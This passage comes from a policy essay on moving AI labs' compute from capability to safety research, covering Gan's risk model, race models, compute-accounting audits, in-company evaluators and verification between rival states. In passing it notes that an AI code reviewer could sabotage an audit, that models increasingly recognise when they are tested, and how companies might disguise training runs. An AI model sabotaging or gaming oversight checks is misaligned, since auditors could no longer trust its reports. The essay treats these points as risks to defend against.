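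Some of this danger builds up with time, because a model in use has new chances every month to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. The rest comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Suppose a company takes 10 months over a step, with a risk of 0.2 percent a month and 1 percent for the step itself. The total risk is about 3 percent, or about 5 percent if the step takes 20 months. Going slowly therefore raises the risk unless safety researchers learn something useful in the meantime.

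In the model they do learn, and what they learn lowers every later risk in the same proportion:

risk per month = (risk from time + risk per step × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety researchers with 5 percent of compute learn enough to halve the remaining danger about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Tripling that share to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by 37 percent, so the danger halves about every six months.

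The regulator chooses the split that gives the lowest chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company during a longer delay.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

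If the compute comes from customers, they get less service for 18 months, but new models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their present share, but better models arrive later. That delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the danger at each level for longer.

Slowing capability research has another cost in Gan's model, because it delays when the chips used for that research can serve customers. Gan assumes that they can do so once AI reaches the top-expert-dominating level and capability research ends. The size of this cost depends on whether customers could use the chips.

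Gan compares the two sources after an increase taken from customers has raised safety's share to 14.8 percent and left customers with 35.2 percent. The table shows the effect of giving safety research one more percentage point. I converted Gan's index of service into days of average service.

| Source of the extra point | Service lost | Danger removed | Danger removed per day of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
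| Customers | 6.9 days | 1 | 0.15 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 11.6 days | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 6.5 days | 1.25 | 0.19 |

So customers are the cheaper source if they could use all the freed chips, and capability research is cheaper if they could use none. The point where the two sources are equally good follows from the same numbers:

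1. A point from capability research removes 25 percent more danger, so it is worth up to 6.9 × 1.25 = 8.6 days of service.
2. The later arrival of better models costs 5.2 days, which leaves 3.4.
3. The point also postpones the end of the period by a little over three days. Service is worth nearly three times its average by then, so the postponement covers about 9.9 average days. Its cost is 9.9 multiplied by the proportional jump in service that customers are waiting for.
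4. Gan values service by the square root of compute. If customers' share will jump from 35.2 percent to *c* percent, the value of their service rises by √(*c*/35.2) − 1.
5. Setting 9.9 × (√(*c*/35.2) − 1) equal to 3.4 gives a *c* of about 63.5 percent.

Customers should pay for the extra safety research if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute once capability research ends. Otherwise, some of the money should also come from the capability research budget.

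The threshold is sensitive to facts that nobody knows well. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, a small cut hardly delays it, and the compute for safety research should come from there no matter how much customers can use. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 is higher, at 73 percent, but it also counts uses other than research. If progress responds strongly to compute, with an ε above 0.85, the compute should come from customers even if they couldn't use the freed chips. ε is probably higher when AI does the research, so the two most likely corrections to Gan's baseline have opposite effects on who should give up compute.

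Who should give up compute also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for language models which suggest that additional use is worth much less than existing use. If so, each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more, because they lose increasingly valuable uses. If the value of service grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the compute for safety research should always come from capability research.

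### How far the risk falls

| Plan | If the risk at full speed is 75% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gets 14.8% of compute throughout, at customers' expense | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Customers lose the same amount of service, but safety gets more compute early and less later | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The better plan removes about half of the accumulated danger in both columns. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the 51 percent by less than one point. With a budget this small, the timing of safety research matters much more than who pays for it.

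But a government that believed the 75 percent figure would be unlikely to stop at two months of lost service. If customers could lose 69 percent of their service over the period, the best plan that cut only customer service would leave the risk at 30 percent. Cutting capability research too would lower it to 21 percent if customers could later use all the freed chips, and to 14.5 percent if they could use none. Slowing capability research is therefore a much larger part of an ambitious plan than of a modest one.

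Gan had to assume how productive safety research is, and chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's figure for a regulated industry. Because Gan assumed that safety research works, the results aren't evidence that it does. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50 percent, the better plan would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, with the underlying dangers unchanged, keeping safety at about 14.5 percent of compute lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

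The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps align its successors. If the danger that accrues with time instead continues at its final rate and falls only as safety knowledge grows, catastrophe is nearly certain under either plan.

### Why safety research should come early

A simple version of the better plan gives safety research 26 percent of compute until AI has covered 30 percent of the distance in capability, then 5 percent. By Gan's dates, the switch comes after about 12 months, so "early" means the first two thirds of the period. This plan lowers the risk to 52 percent.

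Early research protects against all the danger still to come, and three quarters of that danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

It still seems odd to cut safety research to its minimum just before the most dangerous stage. The plan does so partly because Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. Under this assumption, researchers learn as much from a tenth of the company's compute in the first month as in the thirteenth, when that tenth contains four times as many chips. If learning grew with the square root of the number of chips, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to do the research early, but the longer protection from early research still would be.

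The plan also assumes that lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. Gan finds that raising safety research's share relative to customers' could make sense only if the research became more than about three times as productive over the period. That might well happen if the hardest problems appear only in the most capable models, as opponents of slowing capability research often argue. I therefore trust the advice to start early more than the advice to cut back later.

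### What spillovers change

Gan also considers the case where safety research advances capability a fifth as much as capability research does, the same ratio the AI Futures Project assumed. If the regulator keeps safety at 14.5 percent of compute, this spillover raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, because capability arrives slightly sooner and safety researchers have less time to prepare.

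The larger effect of spillovers is on how much research the regulator can move to safety. Better models reach customers sooner, so customers lose less service than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this could move more research to safety and lower the risk by another 5.4 points. But not knowing how productive safety research is adds less than 0.3 points of risk in Gan's tests, because the best split is nearly the same whether productivity is high or low. Measuring spillovers would therefore help a regulator choose a split, although the productivity of safety research matters far more to whether any split works.

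### What competitors would choose for themselves

In Gan's model, the company obeys the regulator, and its rivals appear only as a 12-month limit. Other economists and philosophers have modelled how developers choose between speed and safety when each decides for itself.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave each team a capability, drawn at random, and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When capability ranges from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

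| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. A team without that knowledge has less reason to do so.

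*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms means more danger, because each moves resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to lose on average from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that staying out of the race wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, which is much like Tan's reasoning about rival countries. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the model suggests its competitors should slow down as well, unlike company B in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

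When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. This is a reason to be cautious about taxing all chips or slowing their supply. It is a weaker objection to a capability cap, because a company under a cap can still use as many chips as it likes for safety.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects safety. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If every developer uses four times as much compute, divided as before, safety is multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). It rises by 41 percent if θ is 0.5 and falls by 29 percent if θ is 1.5. Making compute more expensive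 for everyone therefore improves safety only if θ is above 1, and nobody knows whether it is.

In these simulations, subsidising compute for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes the race more dangerous. A very large subsidy works, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. IFP's proposed subsidy would pay specifically for alignment teams' compute, so it would probably do better than a small general one, as long as companies didn't respond by moving their own chips to capability research.

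### When restraint can last without a government

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting how fast they advance capability, while safety advances steadily at a pace below their top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

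In a simplified case, both firms' profits grow by 4 percent a month when they race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research lowers their monthly growth by 2 percentage points, so they are better off if both slow down when racing carries a risk of disaster above 2 percent a month. If safety research advances at three quarters of their top speed, that threshold falls to 1 percent. The firms might still race when the risk is above the threshold, because each may be tempted to get ahead.

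Redirected research could therefore reduce danger directly and also lessen what rivals lose by holding back. Gan's estimates leave out this second benefit, which has limits. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly the maximum pace of capability.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose a safety level only once and a team that learns about a rival can only compete harder. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. AI companies make such choices continually, so their model is probably the better guide.

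Human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This also gives some support to the idea that restraint depends on rivals' behaviour, though the participants had much less at stake than a company's leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

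### Growth and the danger of standing still

Economists who study long-run growth have looked at the same trade-off for whole societies. In a 2016 model that Gan describes, Charles Jones divides researchers between developing ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, a society should move more of its research to safety as it gets richer.

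Gan advises the opposite, starting with safety and cutting back. The models differ because Gan gives a unit of lost service the same weight throughout the 18 months and assumes that the danger then ends. Jones's reasoning suits a society that keeps getting richer and still faces danger, so it may be the better guide if AI remains dangerous for decades.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Faster growth can reduce total risk by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. It also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

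Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is weaker if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. Suppose the risk per month rises with the square of the speed of research. A society that doubles its speed then faces four times the monthly risk for half as long, so its total risk from that research doubles. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which they accept that faster growth raises the risk from research in such a case.

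This is a good argument against slowing everything down equally, but redirection slows capability research to speed up safety research. Gan's model includes the danger of staying longer at each level, and in the baseline the extra safety knowledge outweighs that danger. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the extra knowledge no longer outweighs the danger, and taking compute from capability research would remove less danger than taking it from customers.

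### Whether more compute or staff speeds up safety research

The reduction in risk therefore depends heavily on the returns to safety research, and there is very little evidence about them. Gan assumed the square-root relationship. Jensen and colleagues assumed a similar one, and noted in 2023 that there was far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

They cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which results on some safety benchmarks improved with scale. In the 2022 study, Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models got larger. But better test behavior in larger models doesn't show that a safety team with more chips makes discoveries faster. Part of the improvement may also reflect general capability, as with many of the benchmarks that Ren, Basart and colleagues examined.

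OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for safety research could have been a large and useful test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the safety team in 2024, and they cite a report that the company did not keep its pledge. The episode shows that such pledges are fragile, but it gives almost no evidence of what the compute would have achieved.

Some safety problems can be reduced with a modest amount of compute. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced misaligned choices in small models with training runs that a large company could finish in minutes. But we can't infer from this result how much the next ten projects would add, particularly if researchers have already tried the most promising ideas.

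Safety research may also be shorter of good researchers than of chips. If nine tenths of its progress needs no dedicated compute, tripling its share of compute speeds up learning by only 7 percent, compared with 37 percent in Gan's baseline. Gan's funding threshold then rises above 100 percent, so capability research should always pay, mainly because slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time. In that case, moving people might help more than moving chips, although capability researchers would need time to learn a new field and might not be as good at it.

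Companies could measure some of this within months. One group could train models with hidden aims, and other teams, randomly assigned different numbers of chips and researchers, could try to find those aims. If teams with four times the compute found them about twice as fast, it would look reasonable to assume that the speed of that kind of work grows with the square root of compute. If they were barely faster, regulators would have a strong reason to focus less on safety's share of compute and more on how much time safety researchers have.

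## Checking redirection inside a company that cooperates

In mid-2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new Superalignment team, whose job was to stop future AI from disempowering or killing humanity. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received that compute. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 or 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

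Outsiders had to rely on leaks because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its chips. The pledge was also open to interpretation. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured at the time, over four years. Suppose that meant 20 units out of 100, and the company's compute doubled in the first year. The promised 20 units would then be only 10 percent of the total, and a team with 1 or 2 percent of the total would have 2 to 4 units. That looks like a broken promise, but an outsider couldn't have proved it, because OpenAI could say it planned to deliver most of the 20 units in the fourth year.

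The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. After that, even an honest employee might have struggled to say how much compute went to the work OpenAI had promised to fund.

If OpenAI had published accurate accounts, they could have shown that the team received its 20 percent of compute. Checking whether the team used that compute for safety research would have required separate evidence. So would checking whether OpenAI's models improved more slowly as a result, since the company could have bought more chips for capability research.

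### Accounting for every chip-hour

The verified compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would mainly show whether compute moved. A company would start by recording every job on its chips in a database. Each entry would give the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates, along with details that depend on the job:

| Type of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, the code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
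| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and the conversation if the company keeps it |
| Running models for staff | The same details, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs it watches |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work themselves. If a safety researcher asks an agent to study deception and the agent launches 40 training runs, an auditor can trace all 40 back to the request and ask what they were for.

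Different records also have to agree. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, a misuse monitor has read 41 million tokens, the same number as one of the customer jobs. A company that disguised a training run as customer service would have to invent both a customer and a monitor that had read the customer's conversations.

Next, the company converts its chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100. If the safety team has 100 old chips and the capability team has 100 new ones, each three times as fast, the safety team has half the chips but only a quarter of the compute. If the company claimed that the new chips were only twice as fast, safety's share would appear to be a third. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would make it harder to meet a pledge with the oldest hardware.

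Regulators will need common accounting rules. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that ambiguous accounting creates loopholes. It proposes seven principles for standards that are harder to game, work the same way at every company and don't discourage efforts to reduce risk.

The company then sorts the jobs, using the broad definition of capability work discussed earlier, and estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or newly installed. Dean and Larsen's example company would publish these totals:

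| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Other customer work | 19% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows count as capability compute and add up to 66 percent of all chips, or 71 percent of the chips in use. A regulator would have to specify whether a cap refers to all chips or only those in use. If the cap is 15 percent of all chips, a company with 100 units could raise its capability allowance from 15 units to 18 by adding 20 units of old, idle chips.

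Along with the totals, the company would explain its methods, list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate.

Reading the descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects would be a fairly good way to expose widespread relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category went to capability research, and readers always recognised such projects, they would catch at least one about 96 percent of the time. If readers missed such projects four times out of five, the chance would fall to 45 percent. More reports would help, though a large project could appear in several of them and be missed each time. The auditor should also control the random draw, because a company could otherwise repeat it until it got a flattering sample.

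### How the totals could mislead

An auditor has to check that the company uses the visible chips as it claims and that it isn't using others. Lifland argues that even a rule about safeguards needs both checks, because a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody was watching.

Some false totals would require the company to lie, for example by leaving a cluster out of its database or running experiments on chips it reported as idle. Measuring the chips may eventually help expose such lies. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, could detect disguised training from the current a chip drew. But detecting training would not by itself show that the research was on capability, since a safety experiment may involve training too.

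Dean and Larsen worry most about two problems that can arise without outright deception. The first is external compute. If a supplier generates training data on its own chips and sells it to a company, the company's database is accurate but omits the compute used to generate the data. The second is the unintentional misclassification discussed earlier. They would have each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either. Executives might then investigate more carefully before signing, especially if a false statement could make them liable. Some employees could still mislead the executives.

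Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic method strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap gives companies much more reason to cheat. Without a cap, the company in the earlier levy example would gain nothing by disguising extra capability research. Under a cap of 15, a 16th unit would be worth 24 − 0.2 × 16 = 20.8 to it, or 10.8 more than customers would pay. If the company were racing towards superhuman AI, the gain would be 54.

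They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. That is a forecast about a proposed system, so it needs testing on a real company's records. If it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, the consequences depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Reported figure | True figure if the error is 6 points | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
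| No cap | 66% capability | 72% | Progress is 4% faster than the disclosure suggests |
| Cap of 15% | 15% capability | 21% | The company keeps 56% of its full-speed pace instead of 48% |
| Safety floor of 25% | 25% safety | 19% | Most of the required safety research still happens |
| Safety floor of 5% | 5% safety | Possibly none | The floor may achieve nothing |

The estimates of pace, which use Gan's equation with an ε of 0.5, suggest that a company that cheated as much as this audit allowed would still lose most of the speed the cap was meant to remove. A small safety floor is much harder to verify with this audit, which supports the AI Futures Project's decision to check its starting floor of 5 percent through publication instead of a company's labels.

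### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor can't tell from a database alone whether it is complete, so they also need to talk to staff, look at their projects and compare this work with the records. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access, from answers to a fixed set of questions up to a permanent presence inside the company and equipment that monitors its network directly.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He calls this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff.

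Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six people equipment and a place to work. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

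METR's first assessment with this access concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It didn't test whether compute had moved to safety, but it shows what such a team can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which includes the compute Anthropic used for different kinds of training and the test scores of unreleased models.

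A compute audit would need more people. If Anthropic described 30 projects every two weeks and an auditor spent one day checking each, the checks would take three full-time auditors. Others would have to look for missing chips and examine the work the company had classified as capability research or customer service.

METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

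This is good evidence against the harshest reading of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which was written before the assessment came out. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

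The objection about authority still stands. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors because it dislikes their findings, but METR is a nonprofit working at Anthropic's invitation, and its disagreement about the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. A law along the lines of Amodei's November outline could fix much of this by guaranteeing access and letting a government agency choose the evaluators. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a precedent with more authority behind it, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

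In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, more companies promise to accept outside evaluation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which could mean anything from a permanent team to a short visit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the agreement binding. Doing so would be a good opportunity to specify the evaluators' access and include compute records.

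Evaluators who get more access can also end up able to publish less. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. By November, METR had seen much more at Anthropic, but the redactions were also much heavier.

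But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. It could also reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they covered. A compute auditor could similarly report that capability research took 14 percent of compute without naming any experiments. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence would matter even more than if they could check the evidence.

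### Code review, signatures and whistleblowers

A few auditors can't read all the code that thousands of researchers and AI agents produce. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, and considers automated methods the best way to monitor organisations that have declared their work. Several of these methods could also help check whether compute labelled as safety research was used for it.

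One option is to have an AI system read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only what they need to know, for example that a supposed safety project contains a new training method. The inspectors would then see fewer trade secrets. The AI Futures Project notes another advantage over human auditors: people can shut down an AI and erase its memory after the review.

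The reviewer would make mistakes, and many of its warnings would probably be about honest projects. Suppose it checks 10,000 jobs labelled as safety research, and 100 of them are really capability research. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest jobs, human auditors receive 288 warnings, and fewer than a third are correct. The auditors would still have far fewer than 10,000 jobs to check, and they could begin with those that used the most compute.

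Scher worries more about deliberate attempts to defeat the review. A company could withhold some of its code or write code that tricks the reviewer. The reviewing AI could also sabotage the check. This danger seems greatest if the company under review supplied the AI, so auditors should probably use several models from different developers and plant some violations to see whether the models report them.

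Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans before starting. This would make it harder for the company to invent a safety purpose after an experiment produced a better model. But nobody can reliably predict what research will discover, so an unexpected capability gain wouldn't prove that the registered purpose was false. A cryptographically signed record of the code would at least prevent the company from altering the code's history later.

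A cheaper check is to collect signed statements from employees. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly attest that their organisation is following the rules. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false statements.

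This might have worked for OpenAI's pledge. If the company had needed quarterly signatures from the heads of finance, computing infrastructure and the Superalignment team, the team's leaders could have refused to sign, and the public would have learned that something was wrong while the team still existed. But as Scher acknowledges, signatures are weak protection against determined deception, because a company could choose loyal or poorly informed signatories.

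Whistleblowers can expose false accounts that signatories approve. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with potential whistleblowers, legal protection and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. Scher recommends anonymous channels and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

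A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone reports it that year is about 64 percent when 50 people know and about 10 percent when five do. AI agents could therefore make whistleblowing less effective as they take over research that once required a large team. But agents also produce detailed records, and monitoring them closely raises fewer objections than monitoring employees, so auditors may be able to catch some of the violations that would otherwise go unreported.

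### Testing whether capability slowed

Auditors can also measure a company's models to test whether they are improving more slowly, which none of these checks shows directly. If a company reports that it has cut capability compute by two thirds but its models keep improving at the old pace, the auditors should find out why.

This kind of test has to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could make a reasonable case that its progress had barely sped up apart from one jump, but that this case would not hold if the internal models were included. A company could similarly appear to comply with a cap by delaying its releases.

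The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

The largest of these estimates is 2.6 times the smallest. By comparison, Gan's equation with an ε of 0.5 implies that the cut from 66 to 20 percent of compute would reduce a company's pace by a factor of 1.8. The choice of how to analyse the scores could therefore change the estimate by more than the effect that auditors were trying to detect. Auditors could improve their chances of detecting it by agreeing on the tests and the analysis before the cap started, and by measuring several companies for a year or more.

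Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether a company had obeyed a cap. Suppose AI would have doubled the pace of research over the next year, and a cap cuts that pace in half. The company's models will then improve as fast as before, even though it has fully complied. Progress might also slow at a company that cheated, because an important training run failed.

Scher gives two further reasons why test results can't settle the matter. Researchers can't reliably predict how much a given amount of compute or a new method will improve a model, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Unexpected results should therefore prompt an investigation rather than an immediate penalty. For instance, if one company's models improve much faster than its rivals' under the same cap, auditors could start by examining its purchases of outside data and its largest exempt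 projects.

Auditors also need to know which model they are testing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. Auditors could use it to check that a company hadn't substituted a weaker model. It might also help verify a waiting period, by proving that the answers researchers received came from an older model.

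Proving an answer currently has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If a company had to prove one answer in a thousand, chosen after it had given the answers, the overhead would be roughly 7 to 9 percent. But a proof about one answer can't rule out a better model running on chips outside the check.

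### The cost to privacy and trade secrets

To confirm that customer work is really for customers, an auditor may need to read some conversations. These could include medical questions, legal advice or a business's confidential code. Dean and Larsen's database would contain a conversation's text only if the company already keeps it. Some customers have agreements that prevent the company from storing any of their conversations. These agreements protect the customers but make it harder to check whether one of them is doing AI research that benefits the company.

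Software could screen the stored conversations and show people only the suspicious ones. For customers whose conversations leave no record, auditors could look at who owns the account, how much compute it uses and whether the AI company has a financial interest in it. Auditors need to pay little attention to a small business with ordinary usage, but they should visit a new customer that suddenly uses 5 percent of the company's chips.

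Employees could lose privacy as well. Scher's list includes secured offices where researchers can't bring their phones, and monitoring software on work devices. Scher warns that authorities could misuse these powers for surveillance or political repression, or block legitimate research by applying the rules badly. These measures seem excessive for verifying a domestic compute cap, especially if auditors can get most of the information they need from machine records.

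Companies have good reasons to protect those records. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, and a leak could help a less careful rival catch up, which would undermine the audit's safety purpose. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can point out a mistake.

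Public totals can reveal secrets even if the research isn't described. If a company's capability share jumped from 10 to 15 percent in a fortnight, rivals might guess that a large training run had begun. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification, so a company could give the full figures to the auditor and publish them later, or publish only whether it had stayed under the cap. A three-month delay would hide the start of most training runs, but a rival that had slowed down in return might not learn about a violation for three months, unless the auditor had to announce violations immediately.

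## Checking redirection between rival states

An audit inside a company works partly because the government wants it to work. The government can fine the company, protect employees who report cheating, and threaten executives with prison for false statements. If the government itself is cheating, its police guard the secret data centre, a loyal official signs the false statement, and anyone who reports the cheating goes to prison.

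The inspectors are also a bigger threat, because they work for a rival that would like to steal the models they are checking. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) assumes that the country under inspection conspires with all its companies to hide violations, that the inspecting country conspires with its own companies to steal secrets, and that both have hackers as skilled as any in the world.

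One advantage for inspectors is that a government secretly breaking an agreement has to escape detection every time. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from discovery exceeds the expected gain. If a secret project is worth 100 to a government and it would lose 300 if discovered, a chance of detection above one third should deter it. If discovery would bring only a diplomatic protest, a loss of 20, even certain detection won't. So how rivals would respond to a violation matters as much as how well they can detect one.

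### The 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 catalogue groups mechanisms for verifying a ban on AI research into four categories. Many of these mechanisms would also help check a cap or a slowdown.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, records that inspectors can request, monitoring of chip factories |
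| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of what people ask models to do, lists of approved models |
| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Keeping secret methods, and AI models that can do AI research, out of more hands |

The methods for checking declared organisations are much the same as in a domestic audit. A government that cheated would do so mainly through undeclared projects or by misusing declared chips.

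### Finding covert projects through people

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding a covert project. Even a secret data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and any of them might reveal it. Other countries could offer them money, an anonymous way to report, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher and colleagues add that governments would probably sign a strict agreement only if many people feared AI, and some insiders would then share that fear.

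Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and agents can pose as sellers of unmonitored chips to see who wants to buy. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The odds of a leak depend heavily on how many people know the secret, as they do in a company.

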